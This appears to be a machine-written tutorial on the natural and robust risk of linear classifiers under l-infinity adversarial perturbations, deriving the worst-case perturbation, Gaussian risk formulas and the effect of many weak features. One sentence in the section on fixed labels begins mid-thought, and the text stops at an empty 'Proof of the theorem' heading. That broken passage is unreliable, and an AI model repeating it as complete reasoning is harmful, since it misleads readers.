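# Natural and Robust Risk of Linear Classifiers under l-infinity Perturbations, and the Role of Many Weak Features

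## Linear classifiers, feature groups and the two risks

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a fixed weight, adds the results, and assigns one of two labels depending on whether the total is positive or negative. Logistic regression and linear support vector machines both work this way, and so does the last layer of a typical neural network. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Linear classifiers have adversarial examples too, and these models are simple enough that one can often calculate exactly how much damage an attack does.

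Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images. When they moved the pixels up or down by 0.25, on a scale from 0 (no ink) to 1 (ink), the error rate rose to 99%. People can easily read images with changes of that size.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs an artificial version of the puzzle in which every quantity is known. Suppose an input has 10,000 features, and each one averages +0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Guessing the label from a single feature is right about 51% of the time, while guessing from the average of all 10,000 is right more than 99% of the time. But an adversary who can move each feature by 0.06, a small fraction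 of its noise, can reduce the accuracy of the average to below 1%.

Before 2014, researchers usually suspected that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks caused adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a plain sum of many features is enough to cause them. The limit on the change to each feature stays the same however many features there are, but more features allow more changes, and these can all push the sum in the same direction.

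### The score

Write x for the list of features, w for the list of weights and b for the intercept, a constant that shifts the total. The score is

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b,

where d is the number of features. The predicted label is the sign of the score, +1 or −1.

Take three features with weights (2, −1, 2) and intercept −1. For the input (1, 0.5, 0.5) the score is 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5, so the predicted label is +1. Now write y for the true label. The signed score is y times the score. If the input really belongs to class +1, its signed score is 1.5 and the prediction is right. If it belongs to class −1, its signed score is −1.5 and the prediction is wrong. The signed score is convenient because positive always means correct, whichever class the input comes from. (Papers differ on what to do with a score of exactly zero. With the Gaussian data below, that has probability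 zero, so the choice makes no difference.)

Doubling all the weights and the intercept doubles every score but leaves every predicted label unchanged. A score of 1.5 is therefore large or small only relative to quantities such as the noise in the scores or the amount by which an adversary can shift them.

Because the score is a sum, we can also split it by feature group, which is any set of features we want to treat as a unit. In the example, features 1 and 3 together contribute 3, feature 2 contributes −0.5 and the intercept contributes −1. The most important groups here are the strong features and the weak ones.

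### Norms and the adversary's budget

A norm measures the size of a vector, and three of them come up constantly. For the weight vector (2, −1, 2):

- The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values: 2 + 1 + 2 = 5.
- The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squares: √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. This is ordinary length.
- The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value: 2.

The adversary can change every feature at once, each by at most ε (epsilon), the l-infinity budget. That is, it replaces x with x + δ, where the perturbation δ has l-infinity norm at most ε.

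An l-infinity budget allows a large total change when there are many features. Suppose an input has 401 features and the budget is 0.3. An l-infinity adversary may move every feature by 0.3, which gives a perturbation with an l2 norm of about 6. An adversary limited to an l2 norm of 0.3 can move each feature by only about 0.015 if the change is spread evenly. A claim that a classifier is robust therefore means little unless it specifies both the norm and the budget. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats both as part of the specification and adds that neither the l-infinity norm nor the l2 norm is a perfect model of human perception.

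Goodfellow and colleagues tied ε to the precision of the measurements. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range. A sensible classifier should not change its answer because of differences the sensor discards, even when every pixel differs at once. This is a good argument for very small values of ε, but it doesn't obviously justify the 0.25 they used for handwritten digits. For those, they argued that the images are close to black and white, so a moderate change in grey leaves the digit readable.

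### Natural risk and robust risk

Natural risk is the probability that the classifier errs on an unaltered input:

natural risk = P( sign(w·x + b) ≠ y ).

Robust risk is the probability that, for at least one perturbation within the budget, the classifier's prediction differs from the true label y of the unaltered input:

robust risk = P( there is a δ, with no entry larger than ε in size, such that sign(w·(x + δ) + b) ≠ y ).

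Many papers say "standard risk" or "classification error" for natural risk. Accuracy is one minus risk in both cases.

The earlier input (1, 0.5, 0.5) has true label +1 and score 1.5. If ε is 0.2, the adversary lowers the score most by moving every feature 0.2 in the direction that reduces it. This gives (0.8, 0.7, 0.3) with a score of 0.5, which is still positive, so the input is safe at this budget. If ε is 0.4, the adversary can reach (0.6, 0.9, 0.1), where the score is 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.5 and the predicted label flips to −1. This input therefore adds nothing to natural risk, but it counts towards robust risk at ε = 0.4.

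The adversary may also choose to do nothing, so an input that the classifier already gets wrong counts towards robust risk, and robust risk can never be lower than natural risk. Robust risk therefore differs from the rate at which an attack flips predictions. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that the two events coincide on inputs that the classifier gets right but can differ on those it gets wrong. If natural risk is 10% and robust risk is 35%, the adversary is responsible for 25 percentage points of the robust risk.

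A more serious worry about the definition is that it holds the label fixed while the input changes. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, point out that a small perturbation can sometimes change the input's correct label. Robust risk then penalises a classifier for correctly changing its answer. They propose counting a perturbation only if a reference classifier (human vision, for images) gives the same answer before and after it. They prove that if the reference is the classifier with the lowest possible natural risk, accuracy and robustness no longer conflict. With the label held fixed, their proof also requires that the reference classifier's answer almost never change within the perturbation budget.

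Overlapping Gaussian classes violate that condition, since some inputs always fall close to the boundary. So part of the robust risk in the Gaussian model comes from inputs whose most likely label changes under the perturbation.

a fair objection to some readings of robust risk, and a weak one to its use for the 3s and 7s, where people still see the original digit. The fixed-label definition remains the common one, and the calculations that follow use it.

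### A Gaussian model of the data

Calculating either risk requires assuming a distribution for the data. The usual model draws the label y as +1 or −1 with equal probability, then draws the features from a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and covariance Σ. The vector μ lists the average of each feature in class +1, and the averages in class −1 are −μ. The matrix Σ describes the noise around these averages. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual features, and its other entries measure how much pairs of features vary together, as neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to do.

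Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, used a version of the model in which all features are independent and equally noisy. They regard its simplicity as a strength, because if robustness is hard to learn here, it is also hard to learn in richer problems that contain this one. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) also covers correlated features. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, allows a general Σ but uses an l2 budget, and counts a robust error whenever a perturbation within the budget can bring the signed score to zero or below.

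Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, show that when one class is more common, the best intercept depends on the logarithm of the odds between the classes. When the classes are equally likely, that logarithm and the best intercept are both zero. With b = 0, the signed score is w·(yx). Since yx has the same Gaussian distribution in both classes, with mean μ and covariance Σ, the signed scores of all inputs follow a single Gaussian distribution.

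The classifier errs when a draw from that curve falls below zero. How often this happens depends only on the standardised margin, which is the mean signed score divided by its standard deviation. The normal distribution function Φ turns the margin into a probability. Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 comes out at or below t:

Φ(t) = (1/√(2π)) ∫ exp(−s²/2) ds, with s running from −∞ to t.

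For a standardised margin m, the error rate is Φ(−m).

| Standardised margin | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.13% |

For instance, if the signed score has mean 4 and standard deviation 2, the margin is 2, and an error occurs only when the score falls at least two standard deviations below its mean. A margin can also be negative, and at −3 the error rate is 99.87%, far worse than guessing. In the example with 10,000 features, the attack lowers the margin from 3 to −3.

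The running example is a smaller data set with one strong feature, whose class means are +2 and −2, and 400 weak features, whose class means are +0.15 and −0.15. All 401 features are independent and have variance 1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a margin of 2 and an error rate of 2.3%, while one that uses a single weak feature has a margin of 0.15 and an error rate of 44%.

### Weak features and non-robust features

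"Weak" and "non-robust" describe different properties of a feature, though people often use them interchangeably. A feature is weak if its class mean is small relative to its standard deviation, so that it predicts little alone. A feature is non-robust if its class mean is smaller in absolute value than ε, because the adversary can then cancel or reverse it.

All four combinations are possible. The table below gives one feature of each kind and the error rate of a classifier that uses only that feature, first without an adversary and then against an adversary with a budget of 0.3.

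| Feature | Class mean | Standard deviation | Natural risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and robust | 2 | 1 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Strong and non-robust | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.13% | 99.87% |
| Weak and robust | 2 | 20 | 46.0% | 46.6% |
| Weak and non-robust | 0.15 | 1 | 44.0% | 56.0% |

The strong but non-robust feature is almost always right without an adversary and almost always wrong with one. The weak but robust feature performs poorly in both conditions, and the adversary affects it only slightly.

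Weak features are easy to confuse with non-robust ones in the running example because every feature has the same variance. The weak features are therefore the ones with small means, and small means are the ones that fall below ε. But whether these features are non-robust still depends on the budget ε. At ε = 0.1, all 400 weak features are robust. At ε = 0.15, the adversary can exactly cancel their means, and at ε = 0.3, it can give them the distribution they have in the opposite class.

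Comparing a feature's mean with ε only makes sense in the units in which the adversary works. Multiplying a feature by 10 multiplies both its mean and its noise by 10, so a weak feature stays weak. Nor does the larger mean make the feature robust if the adversary acts on the original measurement, because the adversary's budget is also ten times larger in the new units.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) call a feature useful if its product with the label is positive on average, and robustly useful if that average stays positive after the worst permitted perturbation. For a single Gaussian feature with positive mean μᵢ, the two averages are μᵢ and μᵢ − ε, so the feature is robustly useful exactly when its mean exceeds the perturbation budget ε. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) restates the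 idea for several classes, calling a feature non-robust if a small perturbation can switch it from indicating the correct class to indicating another.

A linear classifier can be robust even when each of its features is weak. In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, the class means have a typical size of 1, while the standard deviation may grow with the fourth root of the number of features. With enough features, each one becomes weak, but the typical mean is still well above a perturbation budget of 0.25. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, given enough training data, a linear classifier in this model can keep its robust risk at or below 1% for budgets up to 0.25. It pools many weak features, like the fragile classifier of Tsipras and colleagues, but here the means are typically larger than ε.

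## Deriving the worst perturbation and the two risk formulas

An adversary can find the best attack on a linear classifier without a search, by choosing the best change to each feature separately. This works because the score is a sum with one term per feature, and the budget limits each feature independently.

### The worst change to each feature

Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the signed score to

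y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) + y w₁δ₁ + y w₂δ₂ + … + y w_d δ_d.

The adversary wants each added term to be as negative as possible. Take an input from class +1. If the weight w_j is positive, the adversary should lower feature j by the full ε, and if the weight is negative, the adversary should raise it by ε. For class −1 the directions reverse. One formula covers all these cases:

δ_j = −y ε sign(w_j).

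The j-th term then equals −ε|w_j|. No permitted change does better, because y w_j δ_j can't be larger in size than ε|w_j|. And since the budget lets the adversary change every feature at once, all the terms reach their minimum together. The signed score falls by

ε|w₁| + ε|w₂| + … + ε|w_d| = ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the l1 norm of the weights. So the adversary can make the classifier err exactly when the signed score is below ε‖w‖₁ (apart from ties).

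The three-feature classifier from before has an l1 norm of 5, and the example input has a signed score of 1.5, so the prediction flips once the budget exceeds 1.5/5 = 0.3.

That ratio, the signed score divided by ‖w‖₁, is the l-infinity distance from a correctly classified input to the decision boundary. Zhao gives the general rule, which pairs each norm on the perturbation with a matching norm on the weights. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, use the ratio as a guarantee. It takes one score and one l1 norm to compute, and it holds against every attack within the budget, including attacks nobody has tried.

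Their classifiers first compress an image into a few features, each a weighted sum of pixels, and then classify those features. The adversary changes pixels, so the relevant l1 norm is that of the combined weights on the pixels. It would be a mistake to use the weights on the features. For example, if the classifier uses a single feature, the plain sum of 100 pixels, and gives it a weight of 1, the l1 norm is 100, but the mistaken calculation would give 1.

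Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the same loss as εmn, where n is the number of features and m is the average size of a weight. This form shows more clearly why the loss can grow with n.

### One attack per class

The formula for δ contains the label and the signs of the weights, but not the input x. The adversary can therefore prepare a single perturbation, −ε sign(w), for every input in class +1 and use its negative for every input in class −1. (This assumes that every change within the budget is allowed. If pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, for example, the adversary can't darken a pixel that is already black.)

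We can also treat the attack as a change in the data set. Every input in class +1 moves by the same amount, so the class mean moves from μ to μ − ε sign(w) and the noise around it doesn't change. The other class mean moves to the mirror image of this point. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) use this in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, for a model where all features have the same mean. Their robust classifier is the best ordinary classifier for data whose class centres lie ε closer to zero in every feature.

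It is easy to get a sign wrong here. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) points out that the attack subtracts a fixed amount from the signed score, which is different from shifting the raw score of both classes in the same direction. A shift in one direction hurts one class and helps the other. The logistic loss that Goodfellow and colleagues printed for adversarial training has this problem: it multiplies the term ε‖w‖₁ by y, which is right for class +1 but has the wrong sign for class −1. The corrected loss is

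log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

### Why one gradient step is enough

Goodfellow and colleagues also introduced the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes little computation and works on any model with a gradient. The attacker computes how the loss changes with each input feature, then moves every feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a neural network, this only approximates the worst perturbation, because the gradient changes as the input moves.

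For logistic regression it is exact, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted. The loss on an unaltered input is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), and its gradient with respect to x is

−y p w,

where p is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. The size of p depends on the input, but p is always positive, so it has no effect on the signs. Taking signs and multiplying by ε gives −yε sign(w), the worst perturbation derived above. The same holds for any differentiable loss that strictly decreases as the signed score increases. Splitting the attack into many small gradient steps gains nothing, because the steps all go in the same direction and end at the same point.

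The 99% error rate that Goodfellow and colleagues measured on handwritten 3s and 7s is therefore the highest that any attack with a budget of 0.25 per pixel could have caused on those images. An error rate under attack is normally only a lower bound on the robust risk, since a stronger attack might cause more errors.

### Random noise of the same size

Suppose that instead of an adversary, chance alters the features, and each δ_j is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between −ε and ε. Each draw has mean 0 and variance ε²/3, so the change in the score has mean 0 and variance ε²(w₁² + … + w_d²)/3. Its standard deviation is

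ε‖w‖₂/√3.

The l2 norm appears because random changes mostly cancel, while the adversary's changes all push the same way.

In the running example, take w = μ, so that the strong feature has weight 2 and each of the 400 weak features has weight 0.15. The l1 norm is 2 + 60 = 62 and the l2 norm is √(4 + 9) ≈ 3.61. With a budget of 0.3, the adversary moves the score by 18.6, while random noise typically moves it by about 0.62, which is 30 times less. To match the attack, random noise would need at least the right sign on all 401 features, which has a 1 in 2⁴⁰¹ chance of happening.

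Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, instead divide the size at which random noise changes the label with some fixed small probability by the smallest adversarial budget that changes it. For uniform noise of this kind, they prove that the ratio is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ up to constant factors that depend on the chosen probability.

In the running example, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is about 17. For an input with a signed score of 13, the adversary needs a budget of 13/62 ≈ 0.21 to flip the prediction. Uniform noise needs a range of about ±2.7, 13 times as large, to flip it even 1% of the time.

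The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ depends on how evenly the classifier spreads its weight across features. If only one feature has a non-zero weight, the ratio is 1, and random noise and adversarial noise are about equally dangerous. If all d weights are the same size, it reaches its maximum, √d. For a weight vector that points in a random direction, Franceschi and colleagues show that it approaches about 0.8√d as the number of features grows. For an l2 budget, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that linear classifiers withstand random noise better than adversarial noise by a factor of about √d, whatever the weights, because only about 1/√d of a random perturbation's length lies along w.

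Franceschi and colleagues use uniform noise to model rounding error, such as the error from storing an image with fewer grey levels. A classifier can tolerate coarse rounding and still fail against a deliberate change of the same size per pixel, so we learn very little about its robust risk by testing it with noise.

Training with noise doesn't seem to help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained neural networks on handwritten digits with random changes of ±0.25 to every pixel, and others with uniform noise in the same range. Under the fast gradient sign attack, their error rates were 86.2% and 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for a similar network trained without noise. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

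### From the loss to the two risks

The analysis of the attack so far holds for any data. Computing an error rate also requires the distribution of the signed score, which follows from the Gaussian model.

With b = 0, the signed scores follow a single Gaussian distribution with mean w·μ and variance w′Σw, which is the sum of w_i w_j Σ_ij over all pairs of features. When the features are independent, only the terms with i = j remain, so each feature contributes its squared weight times its variance.

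The standardised margin is therefore w·μ/√(w′Σw), which gives

natural risk = Φ( −w·μ / √(w′Σw) ).

The adversary subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from every signed score, so the whole bell curve slides to the left without changing its shape. Therefore

robust risk = Φ( −(w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / √(w′Σw) ).

The two formulas differ only in the term ε‖w‖₁. The robust risk exceeds the natural risk by the probability that the signed score lies between 0 and ε‖w‖₁, where the classifier labels the original input correctly but the adversary can make it err.

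Suggala and colleagues state this pair of formulas for independent features with equal variance, as do Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, give the robust formula for any covariance and any norm. For a different norm, the dual norm replaces ‖w‖₁. The dual norm is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change the score. For an l2 budget, it is again the l2 norm.

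Kumano sets the l2 budget to ε√d, the radius of the smallest l2 ball that contains every l-infinity perturbation of size ε, so the l2 adversary is at least as strong as the l-infinity one. In the running example, the l2 adversary lowers the score by 21.7, compared with 18.6 for the l-infinity adversary.

Carmon and colleagues use the same comparison between norms to bound the attack's effect. The l1 norm is never more than √d times the l2 norm, so with independent features of standard deviation σ, the attack lowers the standardised margin by at most ε√d/σ, whatever the weights. A classifier whose natural margin is well above this limit is therefore robust. In the earlier example with 10,000 features, the limit is 6 and the attack reaches it. In the running example, the limit is also about 6, the natural margin is 3.6, and the attack lowers it by 5.2.

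A classifier's natural risk does not determine how much of this damage it will suffer. Dan and colleagues compare two data sets with independent features of variance 1 and a budget of 6/√d. In one, every feature has a class mean of 6/√d. In the other, one feature has a class mean of 6 and the rest have means of zero. Weighting the features by their means gives both classifiers a margin of 6, so each misclassifies about one input in a billion. The first classifier's robust risk is 50%, but with 10,000 features the budget is 0.06 and the second classifier's margin drops only to 5.94.

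### Splitting the formulas by feature group

The mean, the loss and the variance are all sums, so we can split them by feature group. Write S for the strong features and W for the weak ones:

mean = w_S·μ_S + w_W·μ_W

loss = ε‖w_S‖₁ + ε‖w_W‖₁

variance = w_S′Σ_SS w_S + w_W′Σ_WW w_W + 2w_S′Σ_SW w_W.

Here Σ_SS and Σ_WW contain the covariances within each group, and Σ_SW contains those between the groups. If the groups are uncorrelated, the last term vanishes. The risks don't add up this way, because Φ applies to the totals.

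Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, study a set-up in which the split is especially simple. All features in a group have the same mean, μ₁ for the robust group and μ₂ for the non-robust one, and no weight is negative. The mean signed score after the attack is then

(μ₁ − ε)‖w₁‖₁ + (μ₂ − ε)‖w₂‖₁,

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights on the two groups. A group helps against the adversary if its mean exceeds ε and hurts if it doesn't, in proportion to the total weight on it.

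The running example fits this pattern. With w = μ and ε = 0.3, the mean after the attack is 1.7 × 2 − 0.15 × 60 = −5.6. The table gives the full calculation. For each column, the last two rows give the risks of a classifier that uses only that column's features.

| | Strong feature | 400 weak features | All 401 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean signed score | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Loss to the adversary | 0.6 | 18 | 18.6 |
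| Mean after the attack | 3.4 | −9 | −5.6 |
| Variance | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Natural risk | 2.3% | 0.13% | 0.016% |
| Robust risk | 4.5% | 99.87% | 94% |

The standard deviation of the full score is √13 ≈ 3.61, so the natural margin is 13/√13 ≈ 3.61 and the margin under attack is −5.6/√13 ≈ −1.55. Adding the weak features to the strong one reduces the natural risk from 2.3% to 0.016% but raises the robust risk from 4.5% to 94%. The weak features account for 69% of the mean signed score and 97% of its reduction under attack.

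Carmon and colleagues note that the weights w = μ give the lowest possible natural risk when the features are independent and equally noisy, so ordinary training should approach these weights with enough data.

Random noise of the same size adds only 0.39 to the variance of 13 and raises the error rate from 0.016% to about 0.019%. Using the wrong sign for one class also gives a misleading error rate. If every feature of every input shifts by −0.3 regardless of the label, the classifier gets 94% of class +1 wrong and almost none of class −1, for an average error of 47%.

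The comparison between the two classifiers depends heavily on the budget:

| Budget ε | Robust risk, all features with w = μ | Robust risk, strong feature only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016% | 2.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.30% | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| 0.15 | 15% | 3.2% |
| 0.2 | 43% | 3.6% |
| 0.3 | 94% | 4.5% |

The single strong feature becomes the better choice at a budget of about 0.1, even though the weak features, with class means of 0.15, are still robust at that budget. After the attack, the weak features still add 3 to the mean signed score, but they also raise the variance from 4 to 13, which is too much noise for that gain. Their weights are too large, and a classifier that gave them smaller weights would do better than either one in the table.

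The 94% also depends on holding the label fixed. The alternative definition of Suggala and colleagues ignores perturbations that change a reference classifier's answer, so the result depends on the reference. If the reference is the classifier with the lowest natural risk, it is the same as the classifier in this example, so no perturbation can change one answer without changing the other, and the adversarial risk is zero. If the reference is a person who looks only at the strong feature, most of the 94% remains, because a shift of 0.3 seldom changes the sign of a feature with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The formulas don't determine which reference is appropriate.

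### Correlated groups

Suppose the strong feature has a correlation of 0.03 with each weak feature, and the weak features are still independent of one another. The cross-term is 2 × 2 × 0.15 × 400 × 0.03 = 7.2, so the variance rises from 13 to 20.2. Each correlation is small, but together the 400 correlations increase the variance by more than half.

The mean stays the same, and so does the loss, which depends only on the weights and the budget. The adversary can move features independently even if they usually vary together. Natural risk rises from 0.016% to 0.19%, but robust risk falls from 94% to 89%. Extra noise brings any error rate closer to 50%, so it raises natural risk, where the margin is positive, and lowers robust risk, where the margin is negative, though this reduction offers little defence.

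### Intercepts and unequal classes

An intercept b raises the score of every input by the same amount. It therefore adds b to the signed scores of class +1 and subtracts b from those of class −1. The attack still costs ε‖w‖₁ in both classes, because b multiplies no feature and the adversary can't touch it. If the classes have probabilities π₊ and π₋, then

robust risk = π₊ Φ( −(w·μ + b − ε‖w‖₁)/√(w′Σw) ) + π₋ Φ( −(w·μ − b − ε‖w‖₁)/√(w′Σw) ).

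Setting ε to zero gives the natural risk. Dobriban and colleagues derive the same form by reducing the problem to one dimension. They scale the weights to an l2 norm of 1 and treat the score as a single feature that an adversary can move by ε‖w‖₁.

With equally common classes, an intercept of 2 in the running example raises the natural risk from 0.016% to 0.058%. The robust risk is 84% in class +1 and 98% in class −1, an average of 91%, which is slightly lower than without the intercept. With a huge intercept, the classifier would always answer +1 and have a robust risk of 50%. Ignoring the input is therefore better under attack than using any classifier whose robust risk is above 50%.

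One class can also be noisier than the other. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two features whose class means are +2 and −2, a variance of 2 in class +1 and 1 in class −1, and a budget of 0.5. With both weights equal to 1 and no intercept, the mean signed score is 4 in both classes and the attack removes 1 from each, but the standard deviations are 2 and 1.41. The attack raises the error rate from 2.3% to 6.7% in the noisier class and from 0.23% to 1.7% in the other. For such data, each class's part of the formula uses that class's own standard deviation.

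### Separate budgets

An adversary may be able to change some features more than others. If feature j has its own budget ε_j, the derivation goes through as before, term by term, and the loss becomes a weighted l1 norm:

loss = ε₁|w₁| + ε₂|w₂| + … + ε_d|w_d|.

With one budget per group, the loss is ε_S‖w_S‖₁ + ε_W‖w_W‖₁. A budget of zero means the adversary can't change the features in that group. Suppose the adversary in the running example can change the strong feature by 0.5 but each weak feature by only 0.1. The loss is then 1 + 6 = 7, the margin is 6/3.61 = 1.66, and the robust risk is 4.8%.

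The idea of separate limits is older than most work on adversarial examples. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) considers linear regression and assumes that someone may have corrupted the data used to fit the model. When each feature has its own limit on the corruption, the worst-case problem is equivalent to ordinary regression with an l1 penalty on the weights. This result depends on the limits being uncoupled, meaning that a large change to one feature doesn't reduce how much the others can change. An l2 limit is coupled, so the adversary has to divide it among the features, and the feature-by-feature argument no longer works.

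Budgets can also differ by class. Zhang and colleagues give rare and common classes different budgets during training to stop the model from favouring the common ones. Each class's part of the formula above then has its own ε.

### More than two classes

With several classes, a linear classifier has a weight vector w_k and an intercept b_k for each class k, and it predicts the class with the highest score. An input of class y is safe if its score for y stays above the score for every other class. The lead over class k is

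(w_y − w_k)·x + b_y − b_k,

which is the score of a two-class classifier with weights w_y − w_k. The adversary can therefore reduce this lead by exactly ε‖w_y − w_k‖₁. Steunou and colleagues state the resulting condition: the prediction can't change as long as the lead over each rival class exceeds the budget times the l1 norm of the difference in weights.

The l1 norm of the difference between two classes' weights can be much smaller than the sum of their separate norms. If the true class has weights (3, 1) and its rival has (2, 2), an adversary could lower the true class's score by 4ε or raise the rival's by 4ε, but no single perturbation does both. The weight difference is (1, −1), so the true class's lead falls by at most 2ε. Goodfellow and colleagues made this point about l1 penalties on such classifiers, which overstate the damage because they are calculated as if an adversary could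 attack each class's score independently.

With three or more classes, the fast gradient sign method is no longer guaranteed to be exact. Its gradient combines the weights of all the rival classes, so its signs may not match the best perturbation against any one of them. The adversary can still find the exact attack easily by trying −ε sign(w_y − w_k) for each rival class k and checking whether any of these changes the prediction.

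The risk is harder to write down because an error occurs if any one of several correlated leads falls too low, and in general no single Φ gives that probability. The risk is at least the largest of the pairwise risks and at most their sum.

An exact formula does exist when the classes lie along a line. Dobriban and colleagues add a middle class centred at zero, which the classifier predicts when the score falls between two thresholds. The adversary can push a middle input out on either side, so the safe interval shrinks by ε‖w‖₁ at both ends. With scores of standard deviation 1, thresholds at ±1.5 and ε‖w‖₁ = 0.5, the error rate for the middle class rises from 13% to 32%. If the thresholds are less than 2ε‖w‖₁ apart, the safe interval disappears and the adversary can make the classifier err on every input in the middle class.

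## Calculating what many weak features add

Suppose a classifier has k independent features, each with class means +η and −η (eta) and standard deviation σ, and gives every feature a weight of 1. The signed score then has mean kη and variance kσ², so its standard deviation is σ√k. The l1 norm of the weights is k, so an adversary with budget ε can lower the score by kε. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the margin before the attack and after it:

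natural margin = kη/(σ√k) = √k η/σ

robust margin = (kη − kε)/(σ√k) = √k (η − ε)/σ.

The signal and the damage from the attack both grow as k, but the noise grows only as √k. Adding features therefore multiplies the effect of the difference between η and ε relative to the noise, whether η or ε is larger.

The table uses the weak features of the running example, with η = 0.15 and σ = 1. Each cell gives the margin, with the error rate in brackets.

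| Features k | No adversary | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 (44%) | 0.05 (48%) | 0 (50%) | −0.15 (56%) |
| 25 | 0.75 (23%) | 0.25 (40%) | 0 (50%) | −0.75 (77%) |
| 100 | 1.5 (6.7%) | 0.5 (31%) | 0 (50%) | −1.5 (93%) |
| 400 | 3 (0.13%) | 1 (16%) | 0 (50%) | −3 (99.87%) |
| 3,600 | 9 (almost 0%) | 3 (0.13%) | 0 (50%) | −9 (almost 100%) |

When ε is below η, more features still help against the adversary, but more slowly. A margin of 3 takes 400 features without an adversary and 3,600 at ε = 0.1. In general, the adversary multiplies the required number of features by (η/(η − ε))², which is 9 at ε = 0.1 and 225 at ε = 0.14. At ε = η, extra features don't help against the adversary, and above η they make the classifier perform worse against it.

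For non-negative weights, the robust margin is (η − ε)/σ times ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is largest when all the weights are equal, so equal weights give the largest robust margin when ε is below η and the smallest when ε is above it.

Nonlinear classifiers don't help here either. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) prove that for two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, some linear classifier achieves the lowest robust risk of any classifier. They pair inputs from opposite classes. If the adversary can move both inputs in a pair to the same point, every classifier gets at least one of them wrong. So the error rates in the ε = 0.1 column are the lowest any classifier can achieve with these features, and once ε reaches η, no classifier does better than guessing.

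### Weaker features in larger numbers

In that table each feature stays equally informative as k grows. Now let the features get weaker as their number grows, so that together they carry the same information. If η = mσ/√k for some constant m, then

natural margin = m

robust margin = m − ε√k/σ.

Natural accuracy no longer depends on k, but the damage from the attack grows without limit. However small the budget is, the adversary wins once there are enough features. Here is the calculation for m = 3, σ = 1 and a budget of 0.06:

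| Features k | Class mean η | Natural risk | Robust margin | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.13% | 2.4 | 0.82% |
| 400 | 0.15 | 0.13% | 1.8 | 3.6% |
| 1,600 | 0.075 | 0.13% | 0.6 | 27% |
| 2,500 | 0.06 | 0.13% | 0 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.13% | −3 | 99.87% |

The robust margin reaches zero at k = (mσ/ε)², where η has fallen to ε. With four times as many features, η is ε/2 and the robust margin is the negative of the natural margin.

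### One strong feature beside the weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues add to this setup a strong feature x₁, which equals the label y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are independent Gaussians with mean ηy and variance 1. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) bases its definition of the data on this model.

The feature x₁ takes only the values +1 and −1, unlike the strong feature in the running example, so an adversary with a budget below 1 can't change its sign. With p = 0.95, a classifier that uses only the sign of x₁ is right 95% of the time, with or without such an attack.

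With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, as in the last row of the table, a classifier that averages the weak features is 99.87% accurate. An l-infinity perturbation budget of 0.06 reduces its accuracy to 0.13%.

It would be natural to look for some combination of the strong and weak features that is 99% accurate in both conditions. Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues rules this out. If ε is at least 2η and p is at least ½ but below 1, then

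natural accuracy of at least 1 − δ implies robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p).

This holds for every classifier, linear or not.

### Proof of the theorem

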